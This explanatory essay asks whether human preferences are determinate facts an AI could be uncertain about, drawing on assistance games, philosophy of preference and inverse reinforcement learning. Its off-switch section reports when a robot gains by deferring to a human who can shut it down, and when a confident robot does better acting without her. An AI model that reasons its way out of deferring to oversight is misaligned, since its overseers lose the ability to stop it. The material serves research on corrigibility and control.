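# Whether human preferences are determinate facts that an AI could be uncertain about

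## What an assistance game assumes about the person being helped

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share one goal, but only the person knows it, and the machine has to work it out from what the person does. Engineers usually write down an AI system's objective in advance instead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of building AI on the model of an assistance game. He argues that people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a slightly wrong objective can do a great deal of harm.

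An assistance game seems to avoid the long-running philosophical dispute over whether there are moral facts, meaning truths about what is right or good that hold whatever anyone thinks. A machine that helps one person get what she wants needs only facts about what she wants. Most people would say that such facts obviously exist, but it is less obvious that they have the form or precision the model requires.

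### One goal, known to one player

The formal version of an assistance game goes back to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), whose title was the earlier name for such games. A human and a robot receive the same reward at every step. A reward function sets that reward by giving each outcome or action a number for how much the human wants it. The function has a parameter, θ (theta), which represents whatever is particular to this human's wants. At the start, the value of θ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result.

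Because the robot and the human receive the same payoff, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it. The robot does not adopt the human's wants as its own, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

A small example in the same paper shows what θ represents. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. It does best to make ninety paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, ninety staples if the estimate is below 4/9, and fifty of each in between. The example makes the strong assumption that she has an exact rate at which she would trade staples for paperclips.

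Russell summarises the approach in three principles, which appear in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and again in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its information about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. He uses "behaviour" broadly. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he suggested that a machine could first learn what humans generally want from books, including novels, and then refine that picture for each individual it meets.

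That first picture is what statisticians call a prior: the probabilities the machine gives to the possible reward functions before it has seen this person do anything. After it sees her take an action *a*, it moves to a posterior, the revised probabilities, by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) × P(θ)

The machine takes each thing the person might want, multiplies its old probability by the chance that someone who wanted it would have acted this way, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the interview, Russell gives the example of a man at an ATM. The man presses some buttons and takes the money, and an onlooker concludes that he wanted cash. Then he steps back and does it all again, which would be odd for someone making a withdrawal but less odd for a thief. When the onlooker notices a film camera, the best explanation changes again.

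Everything here turns on the term P(*a* | θ), which links wanting to doing. If people always did what best served their wants, the link would be simple, but they don't. The usual repair is noisy rationality, the assumption that people usually choose what they want more, with errors rarer the more is at stake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is

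P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × U(*c*))

U(*c*) is how much of what she wants the person can expect to get by choosing *c*, and β measures how reliably she chooses. She picks at random when β = 0, and the chance that she picks the best option approaches 1 as β grows. Suppose she picks the worse of two options one time in five when the better one is worth 10 more to her. With the same β, the formula implies that she errs about one time in 65 when the gap is 30, and nearly half the time when the gap is 1.

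Assistance games are still mostly theoretical, but this way of modelling people is widely used. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training an AI model on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers. They also think it describes human error poorly, because people make systematic mistakes that random noise does not capture, such as reacting to how a choice is worded.

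### The off switch in numbers

The most famous result about assistance games comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that has a plan and a human who can turn it off. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or press the switch.

For example, suppose the robot believes there is a 0.6 probability that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0 either way.

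| The robot's move | If the plan is worth +10 | If the plan is worth −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a fully rational person | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs one time in five | +8 | −2 | 4 |

Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A fully rational person lets the plan go ahead when she wants it and stops it when she doesn't, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs one time in five, she allows a good plan only 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time, so the value of waiting falls to 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4.

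Waiting is still the robot's best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a fully rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. Human error reduces this advantage. In this example, the robot does better to go ahead without her once she errs more than four times in ten. That threshold is lower for a robot that is more certain of the plan's value. A robot certain that the plan is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and only 8 from consulting a person who errs one time in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

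The robot benefits from waiting because the human's decision is evidence about which of the two values is correct. Uncertainty alone would not make waiting worthwhile. If the robot could never learn more about what the human wants, it could treat the gamble between +10 and −10 as a certain 2 and behave in exactly the same way.

So each figure in the table presupposes a fact about whether she wants the plan carried out. The +10 and the −10 are two candidates for that fact, and 0.6 is the probability of the first. "Fully rational" means that her choice matches the fact, and "errs one time in five" means that her choice fails to match it that often. Without such a fact, she could not be wrong. The model also needs a fact about how much she wants or would hate the plan, measured on a single scale, because the size of the numbers affects what the robot should do. If the bad case were worth −20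 instead of −10, acting at once would be worth −2, and a robot that could not consult her should switch itself off.

*The Off-Switch Game* calls it a key assumption that the human can be described as acting, at least roughly, on a utility function (a numerical measure of how much she wants things). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the assumption more visible by having "Nature", a stand-in for chance, pick the value of the plan at the outset. The human knows this value, and the robot has only probabilities.

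The human "knows" what she wants here only in the sense that her choices follow her utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she cannot write that function down, which is why the robot is uncertain about it. Later versions relax even this weak sense of knowing, and Russell's essay lists extensions to people who are imperfectly rational and to people who do not know their own preferences. But a person can be ignorant of a preference only if she has one, so the second extension still assumes that there is a fact about what she prefers.

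The same holds for a recent version that lets preferences change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow the human a new preference in every round, but she still observes each one before she acts. The entire sequence is also fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect what she wants next. When they instead let preferences depend on earlier rounds, they prove fundamental limits on how well anyone can learn to assist. Those limits matter for a model of people, because help, advice and even questions might well change what a person later wants.

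### Facts about wants and facts about morals

The claim that Ana wants a cigarette is about her psychology, which makes it a different kind of claim from saying that she ought or ought not to have one. So someone who thinks that all claims about what people ought to do are false, or only express feelings, can still agree that Ana wants a cigarette.

Russell insists on this separation. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, had objected in an essay that there is no universal set of human values with which to align a machine. Russell replied, in a response Gardels printed in *Human-Compatible AI*, that putting values into machines is the mistake he wants to avoid. He prefers the word "preferences" because "values" suggests whatever people use to resolve moral dilemmas, and he means only how desirable someone finds a thing, "from pizza to paradise". The machine's task is to predict which life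 each person would prefer, and there could be a different model for each of billions of people.

An assistance game with one human requires facts about what that person wants, but no moral facts. In the formulas, θ describes her wants, P(*a* | θ) relates them to what she does, and no term represents what she ought to want.

The decision to build a machine that satisfies preferences rests on a view about what machines should do. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this view a normative moral perspective and remark in a footnote that they adopt it without endorsing it. But the view belongs to the builders, so the machine does not have to learn it from the data. A builder who believes there are no moral facts can still hold it as a preference of her own.

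Facts about what people want are harder to separate from value judgments when two people are involved. Russell tells Gardels that if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life outweighs that belief "every time". He may well be right, but data about what the two parties want could not establish that ranking. When wants conflict, the machine also needs a rule for weighing them, and that rule is not itself a fact about what somebody wants. Descriptive facts therefore have the best chance of being enough when the machine is helping only one person.

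*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) argues that assistance games fail because they illegitimately infer what ought to be the case from what is the case. Someone who picks option A over option B might be expressing a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity or a misunderstanding of the options. Spizzirri is right that the recorded choice doesn't distinguish these cases, but whether the person acted on a whim or misread the options is also a question about their psychology. The example shows how little a single choice reveals, but it gives no reason to think that the missing information is moral. Even if there were moral facts, they would not help much because, as Spizzirri himself says, one would still need some way of telling whether a machine had identified them.

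His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an assistance game can express uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one at all. The robot spreads its probabilities over the possible values of θ, and because every value assumes that she has a utility function, the robot treats this as certain.

### Unknown, underdetermined, indeterminate

There are several ways of lacking an answer to the question of what someone wants, and they are easy to run together.

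Suppose a host doesn't know whether a new guest takes milk in her coffee. She has had a preference for years, and he can find out what it is by asking. Assistance games suit cases like this very well. The host might start with a prior that two guests in three take milk, then learn this guest's preference by looking at her cup.

A person's preference is underdetermined when the available evidence does not settle it, though there may be a fact about what the person wants. For example, a grandmother always ate the burnt slice of toast, and years after her death her family still cannot agree whether she liked it burnt or wanted the others to have the good slices. She did want one or the other, but both explanations fit every breakfast that anyone remembers. The term comes from the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives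 the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She cannot have bought six oranges, but she could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and a receipt would settle what she bought. The entry distinguishes cases like this, where only the evidence at hand is too thin, from stronger ones in which all possible evidence would still fit rival theories.

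In an assistance game, a person's actions can leave her goal underdetermined even when the goal itself is definite. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. The first block is the same for both shapes, so the robot learns nothing from it. A little later, placing a block to the side is the only good move towards the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two equally good moves towards the other shape. If the robot initially gave her shape a probability of one in four, seeing this move can raise that to two in five at most, even if the robot assumes she is perfectly rational. It then finishes the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the person choose moves that distinguish the shapes, and that the robot read her moves as hints. If both understand this, a single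 move is enough to show the robot which shape she wants.

Other cases may have no such remedy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann which implies that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from how poorly they pursue it. If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour does not change their relative odds under Bayes' rule, and a robot with no other evidence keeps acting on the average of the two. Its actions may be wrong because of a fact about the person's preferences that it cannot learn.

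In the last case, unlike the others, the preference is indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles it and so no further evidence could reveal an answer. For example, a woman who likes her living room warm consistently says that she is cold at fifteen degrees and comfortable at twenty-one. Quite possibly there is no exact temperature, to a hundredth of a degree, at which the room becomes too cold for her, because her preferences are not that precise. There may be coarser gaps too, as when someone neither prefers one of two careers nor is indifferent between them.

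Philosophers know this pattern from vague words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is impossible to say what the maximum height of a short man is. By contrast, when nobody can tell just by looking whether a boy is obese, his mother might still settle the matter by calculation. W. V. O. Quine, a twentieth-century American philosopher, made a more radical claim of the same form about language. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarizes it, a sentence always has rival translations, and nothing objective in the world can decide which is right. Evidence may also fail to single out one physical theory, but *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003) reports that Quine thought there was a fact of the matter in physics and none in translation.

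An observer may be unable to tell an underdetermined preference from an indeterminate one, because in both cases the data leave the question open. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.6 to "she liked it burnt" is still making a guess that is either right or wrong. But there may be no fact about whether the room becomes too cold for the woman somewhere above 17.43 degrees, and if the robot assigns 0.6 to that, it is hard to say what the number is a probability of.

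## What kind of fact a preference could be

In an assistance game, what the person wants is a fact that exists before the machine acts. The model doesn't specify what kind of fact this is, and researchers who want AI systems to share human values seldom do either. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Economists and philosophers have argued about what preferences are since the late nineteenth century, and five of their answers matter here.

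For familiar wants, it makes little difference which answer is right. A guest who has taken milk in her coffee for years has chosen it many times, would choose it again tomorrow and thinks the coffee tastes better with it. The answers lead to different conclusions about what someone prefers when the question is new to them.

Suppose an AI assistant is sorting Ruth's medical records when it finds that her father, whom she never met, had an untreatable hereditary disease. Ruth has an even chance of carrying the gene, and an old DNA test in the file would show whether she does. She knows none of this and has never considered whether she would want to know such a thing. The assistant can't ask her whether she would want to know about an untreatable inherited disease without revealing a good deal. It has to guess, but she may not yet have a preference that would make the guess right or wrong.

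### Patterns in what people choose

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure this pleasure, and that economics should work only with the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from choices alone. He needed one restriction on them, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper takes one basket of goods when she could have had another, she does not take the other when she could have had the first. Later economists proved that when choices meet somewhat stronger conditions, some utility function fits them all, and they showed how to build one from a finite list of purchases.

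One can use these methods without any view about what preferences are. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) separates them from the bolder claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. On the strictest version of that claim, Ruth prefers knowing to not knowing if and only if she chooses knowing when she could have either. Historians disagree about whether Samuelson meant to go that far.

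The view that preferences simply are choices is attractive because choices are most of the evidence that economists have. If the view is right, economists can't go wrong in inferring preferences from choices. Much of AI takes a similar approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many designers of recommender systems assume that the items users are most likely to engage with are the ones they find most rewarding.

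The standard objection to revealed preference theory is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Guala, in *Preferences*, gives the example of two men who eat at Pizza Bella Napoli on the same evening. Vincent likes it better than its rival, Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but believes that it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. Thoma (2020) replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that economists need only describe the options as the chooser sees them. Vesuvio was then not among Tony's options, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks the two. This answers the objection but gives up some of the theory's appeal, because nobody can see from Tony's dinner which restaurants he thought were open.

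Ruth's case is worse for the theory, since she has made no choice to describe. Whether the assistant guesses that she prefers to know or that she prefers not to know, its guess is wrong under the theory, because she has never chosen either. If we reversed the definition, so that a person prefers A to B if she never picks B when both are available, Ruth would have contradictory preferences. She has never picked either option, so she would prefer knowing to not knowing and also prefer not knowing to knowing.

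Economists do extend their models to choices nobody has faced. In a passage Beck quotes, Bernheim and Rangel describe the usual procedure, which is to estimate a utility function from recorded choices and use it to infer the rest. The assistant could use Ruth's record, which might show that she opens every bank statement the day it arrives and never misses a dental check-up, to predict a choice she hasn't faced. But if nobody ever offers her that choice, then on a strict reading of the theory, nothing could make the prediction true or false.

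### What she would choose

The natural fix is to count the choices Ruth would make as well as those she has made. Salt in a dry jar is soluble because of what it would do in water. Guala says that a system has a disposition to do B in circumstances C when its causal properties are such that it does B when C occurs. He thinks preferences are dispositions of this sort, with the person's beliefs among the circumstances. On this view, Ruth prefers to know if she is now disposed to choose knowing when she believes both options are open. The assistant's guess can therefore be true even if nobody ever asks her.

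Guala's best argument is that this notion usefully describes what very different mechanisms have in common. Tony fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since, first because of a gut feeling, then because he remembered the illness and decided against it, and finally out of habit. It is correct to say that he preferred not to eat it each time. The notion also applies to hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when experimenters give them electric shocks.

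Dispositions can also supply the numbers that an assistance game needs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that a ranking of outcomes is enough when nothing is uncertain, but that under uncertainty we also need to know how a person would choose between gambles. Suppose that for Ruth, learning that she is free of the gene has a value of 1 and learning that she has it has a value of 0. Suppose also that she would be indifferent between going on in ignorance and a gamble that brings the good news with probability *p* and the bad news otherwise. Going on in ignorance is then worth *p* to her. Reading the DNA result is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she prefers to know if *p* is below 0.5. Her dispositions seem unlikely to fix *p* to several decimal places, and if *p* is close to 0.5, whether she prefers to know might well change from day to day.

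A bigger difficulty is that she has many dispositions. She might say yes if a doctor she trusts asked her at a check-up, and no if a form arrived by post in the week after a funeral. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) describes a flat-hunter who picks the flat close to nature if the estate agent's office has beautiful pictures of nature on its walls, and a different flat otherwise, though she thinks the pictures are irrelevant. She has both dispositions, and it is hard to see why one should count as her preference and the other shouldn't.

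Having a preference also differs from being about to acquire one. Someone who would come to love opera after three evenings of it does not love opera now. If Ruth would arrive at an answer by thinking about the question once asked, she may now have only a disposition to form a preference. Experiments in which the form of a question affects the answer make this a serious possibility.

A defender of dispositions can reply that only the stable ones are preferences. Guala himself says that dispositions need some stable features to support useful generalisations. If Ruth would say yes to the doctor, on the form and to a friend over lunch, it is reasonable to conclude that she wants to know, and did before anyone asked. If her answer would vary, there are precise facts about what she would choose in each situation, but no single fact about which option she prefers.

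Even perfectly stable dispositions may not fit a utility function. In another of Guala's examples, a buyer compares three cars on comfort, speed and price.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

To save effort, she picks whichever of two cars is better on more counts, so she picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Nobody could represent these choices by giving each car a number, because X's number would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's. An assistance robot that watches her will look for the θ behind her choices, but no such θ exists.

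### What she thinks is better

Many philosophers regard choices only as evidence of preferences, which they take to be states of mind. Daniel Hausman, who developed the best-known version of this view for economics, defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. Thoma, who rejects the view, explains in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) that it takes a person to prefer one option to another if and only if she evaluates it as better, taking all relevant considerations into account. Ruth might think that knowing would be better for her finances and worse for her sleep, but because a preference is a total evaluation, she doesn't have one in Hausman's sense until she has weighed these considerations against each other. Her preference need not be wise or well informed, and it may rest on a whim.

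On this view, preferences can explain choices. As Beck notes, if preferences were only patterns of choice, then "I chose the vegetarian dish because I prefer vegetarian food" would mean "I chose it because I chose it". The view also makes sense of preferences about things that nobody gets to choose, such as lottery outcomes, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) compares preferences to electrons, which physicists take to be real although they cannot observe them directly either.

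Thoma objects that people seldom form the evaluations this theory requires. In her example, someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To find one consistent set of preferences behind both choices, a theorist has to describe the options as "coffee on a day without an important meeting", "tea on a day with one" and so on, for every circumstance that could affect her. She has not evaluated all these options, and on the first morning she just wanted coffee.

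Hausman answers that nobody has complete and consistent preferences over options described so finely. Economists idealise when they assume otherwise, which does little harm where the neglected details don't matter. He adds that talking about choices rather than preferences doesn't make the problem easier, because seeing someone drink coffee today does not reveal what she would drink with a sore throat. This seems right, but it implies that most people's real preferences have gaps. Erik Angner's *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) argues instead that economics can do without an explicit definition of preference. Perhaps it can, since an economist who predicts well may not care what makes the prediction true, but the assistant with Ruth's file needs to know what would count as getting her wishes right.

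Ruth could have a preference between knowing and not knowing even though she has never compared them. She has probably never compared a salary in euros with a salary in gravel either, but she certainly prefers the euros. Some preferences follow so directly from what a person already cares about that she has them without ever making the comparison.

Whether Ruth's does depends on what kind of gap she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that some gaps in a ranking have exactly one solution, which the person could reach by reflecting. If Ruth plans decades ahead and almost never worries, her gap may be like that. Other gaps have several possible solutions, and nothing yet determines which one she would reach. Some people cannot rank the options at all, such as someone who can't say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant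 panda.

Ruth quite likely values both readiness and peace of mind, and nothing in her life has forced her to weigh them against each other. On Hausman's view, it would then be false to guess that she prefers to know, that she prefers not to know, or that she is indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who think that people construct preferences out of their reasons and values, would expect many cases like hers. An assistance game cannot represent these cases, because every value of θ ranks the two options, even if only as equal. And where Ruth does have an evaluation, it may be no more exact than "much better".

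### What makes the best sense of her

Anyone who takes preferences to be states of mind still has to explain what makes a state of Ruth's brain a wish to know rather than, for example, a fear of finding out. The American philosopher David Lewis (1974) posed this problem using an imaginary man called Karl. Suppose we know every physical fact about Karl, including what particles compose him, his whole history and what would have caused what. From these facts, we have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

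Lewis's approach is a form of interpretationism, a family of views on which a person has whatever desires the best overall interpretation of them attributes to them. Lewis's standards for a good interpretation include a principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires the interpreter would have had in Karl's place. They also include a rationalization principle, which requires those beliefs and desires to make sense of what Karl does, so that if his arm goes up, he has some reason to raise it.

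Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, thought we could not understand a speaker without charity. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Donald Davidson* summarises his view as being that we can understand only someone who is mostly rational, whose beliefs are mostly true and who is "a lover of the good". Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction, holding that a creature has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent.

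Guala accepts the car buyer's circular preferences as a fact about her, but Davidson's version leads to a different verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than". A surveyor who found that rod X was longer than Y, Y longer than Z, and Z longer than X would suspect her measurements. Similarly, an interpreter who finds circular preferences should look for another interpretation. For Davidson, too many such circles would make it unclear what it meant to say that the buyer preferred anything.

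The main strength of interpretationism is that it doesn't require an inner list of wants. The claim that Ruth likes a quiet life is true because it fits with everything else about her, including things she would say or do but never has. The assistant's guess that she prefers to know is true if the best interpretation of her whole life includes that preference, whether or not she has ever put it into words.

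Critics worry that interpretation is too easy. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, on one reading, any behaviour would confirm Lewis's two principles. If Karl walks into a lamp post, an interpreter can always decide that he wanted to. The reply is that the principles limit each other. Hardly anyone in Karl's place would want to walk into a lamp post, so this interpretation makes him rational but fits charity poorly, and it is better to suppose that he didn't see the post. But an interpreter still needs some way to weigh the principles against each other, and people could reasonably disagree about how to do that.

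Different interpretations might then fit equally well. The classic reason to expect this is Quine's claim that a sentence always has rival translations. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist translates it as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, so "attached rabbit part" would fit too, as long as the linguist adjusts the translations of other words, such as "same" and "another". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point from meanings to beliefs, so that no account of a person's beliefs is uniquely correct.

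Two interpretations can differ without leaving a gap in the facts about what Ruth prefers. If one interpreter scores her wants from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, they differ only in scale, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and agree about everything she prefers. A gap requires a disagreement about what she prefers. For example, one interpretation might make sense of Ruth as a planner who would want to know about the gene, and another as someone who guards her peace of mind and would not, and the two might fit equally well.

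On Lewis's view, if two interpretations of Ruth tie for best, her preference is indeterminate on the points where they differ. His followers can't easily say that one interpretation is right and nobody can tell which, because only the best interpretation could make either answer correct. More evidence couldn't break the tie, since Lewis's interpreter already had all the physical facts, including what Ruth would say if someone asked her. But if both interpretations imply that she would hate to hear the news from a stranger, then that is still a fact about her.

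Charity also has the odd consequence that an interpreter who would want to know, in Ruth's place, has some reason to attribute the same wish to her, while an interpreter who wouldn't has some reason not to. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) came to think that he had posed the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way, since there are others of Karl's kind. If facts about other people help determine someone's mental states, then what people like Ruth usually want might help make it true that she wants to know. In an assistance game, what those people want would only be evidence about a preference Ruth already had.

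### What she would want if she knew more

People often want something only because they are missing information. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without realising it, so milk would be hard on his stomach and clear fluids would help. Railton imagined an improved Lonnie, who has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and makes no errors of reasoning, and proposed that what is good for the actual Lonnie is what the improved Lonnie would want him to want. One can also take this as an account of what a person really prefers. In that case, if an improved Ruth would want the actual Ruth to know, then Ruth prefers to know.

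This account is appealing when applied to an AI assistant. A machine that brings Lonnie water seems to serve him better than one that brings him milk, and the account explains why using only his own values. It also allows people to be wrong about what they prefer, which they surely sometimes are.

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati both doubted that the improved person could do this job. Sobel argued that no single person could fully appreciate what all the lives open to her would be like, because some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, nobody can feel what it is like to be innocent of something while vividly aware of it. Rosati added that so much information might change someone deeply, and that it is unclear why the actual person should accept the verdict of someone who may be almost a stranger. Railton's set-up contains part of an answer, since the improved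 Ruth advises the actual one rather than choosing for herself. Thoma suggests idealising less, by correcting only a person's failures to take the best means to her own ends, so that the result is more clearly what she herself wants.

Ruth's case is awkward for Railton's approach because her preference is about whether to know something. A fully informed Ruth already knows whether she carries the gene. Suppose she would want the actual Ruth to hear good news but not bad. Then whether Ruth "prefers to know" depends on her DNA, which seems absurd as a claim about her wishes. An assistant that acted on this preference would also fail to keep bad news from her, because once she understood how it worked, she could infer from its silence that she had the gene. The sensible fix is to keep the test result from the improved Ruth. But that requires deciding what the improved Ruth should know, and "full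 information" can't justify withholding the result.

Being more rational does not guarantee more precise preferences either. Thoma (2026) grants, for the sake of argument, that a rational person would have complete and consistent preferences, but points out that this does not determine which ones. A perfectly rational version of the car buyer would have to break her circle by reversing one of her three choices, and any of them would do. Putting Y above X would make Y her favourite, putting Z above Y would make it Z, and putting X above Z would make it X. Unless her other desires favour one of these changes, there is no fact about which car she would want if she were rational. Thoma raises this as an objection to preference purification, the attempt in economics to recover the consistent preferences behind people's mistakes, but it applies equally to Railton's improved selves.

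### The price of a definite answer

The dispositional view comes closest to guaranteeing a fact about Ruth before anyone asks her. For almost any exact way of asking the question, there is an answer she would give, or at least a probability that she would give it. An ideal adviser might also supply an answer, if someone specifies exactly what the improved Ruth knows and how she reasons. But in both cases, someone other than Ruth has to settle details that the answer depends on, such as which circumstances count or which facts the adviser may have.

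The other views require fewer decisions of this kind, but they don't guarantee a definite answer. The choices Ruth has made are definite, but they don't include this one. Her evaluations may not extend to it, and the best interpretations of her may tie. That seems a more natural description of someone who has never thought about a question.

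## Why behaviour cannot separate what people want from how they err

Even if a person's wants are definite, an assistance robot has to infer them, mostly from what she does. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible, while here the policy is given and the reward function has to be inferred. Economists have studied the same problem for decades as dynamic discrete choice, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the standard models in the two fields are equivalent.

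An observer who has to learn both what a person wants and how rational she is cannot rule out any reward function by watching her behaviour. If the observer already knows exactly how rational she is, some ambiguity remains, but it is mild and there are good ways to reduce it.

### Ambiguity that better data can remove

Some reward functions differ only in scale, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and imply the same preferences. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial. Under noisy rationality, however, behaviour cannot separate the scale of a person's wants from her reliability, because the chance of each choice depends only on β × U, her reliability multiplied by the strength of her wants. Someone who wants everything twice as much but chooses half as reliably would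 behave identically.

Behaviour can also leave it unclear which part of an activity a person values. Suppose Tess climbs a hill every Sunday. The view from the top might be worth 10 to her and the climb itself nothing, or the climb might be worth 9 and the view nothing. If she values a reward one step away at nine tenths of its full value, then at the bottom of the hill the view is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her. Both reward functions therefore predict the same behaviour.

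They differ by what researchers call potential shaping, which turns a reward function *r* into a new one, *r̃*:

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − γ E[Φ(*s′*)]

Here *s* is the situation the person is in, *a* is what she does, and *s′* is the situation she ends up in. E is the average over the situations that might come next, and γ is the discount on later rewards, which is 0.9 for Tess. The potential Φ (phi) can assign any number to each situation. We get from the first account of Tess to the second by setting Φ to −10 at the top of the hill and 0 at the bottom. This adds 0 − 0.9 × (−10) = 9 to the reward for the climb and subtracts 10 from the reward for being at the top.

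Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged because the added terms cancel over time. The formula subtracts an amount for arriving somewhere and adds it back one step later for being there. Only the potential of her starting point remains, and she can't change that by acting differently. Kang shows that shaping also leaves a noisily rational person's behaviour unchanged, because it raises the value of all the actions available to her in a given situation by the same amount.

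Shaping is also the only way two reward functions can produce the same noisily rational behaviour in a fixed environment with a known discount. Kang credits this theorem to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to later work by Cao and colleagues. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to continuous ranges of situations and actions. They add one exception, since behaviour also reveals nothing about rewards in situations the person never gets into.

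Economists usually remove the remaining ambiguity by setting the reward of one action in each situation to zero and estimating everything else relative to it. Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. But the choice of zero can matter a good deal if the environment later changes. An analyst who sets the reward for being at the top of the hill to zero assumes that Tess climbs for the sake of climbing, and so would expect her to ignore a new cable car. If she climbs for the view, that prediction would be wrong.

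We can learn more by watching Tess in a different environment. Suppose a landslide closes the path just below the top. If Tess wants the view, she no longer has a reason to set out, but if she enjoys the climb, she will still go. The shaping term depends on where each action leads, so two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who may choose the environments can determine a reward function over *d* situations, to within an error of ε, after observing behaviour in only about log(*d*/ε) environments.

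More recent results need even fewer environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that two sufficiently different environments are enough for a noisily rational demonstrator. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned reward function can carry over to new environments without being fully identified if the original environments differ in the right way.

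Villin and colleagues also study which environments a learner should choose. In one experiment, a simulated demonstrator moves through mazes with three goals that it values differently, and the learner can pick from a hundred mazes. A learner that picks the most informative maze each time does as well after 20 demonstrations as one that works through the mazes in turn does after 100. It often picks mazes in which walls block every goal. The demonstrator then wanders at random, which shows that it values all the squares it can reach equally.

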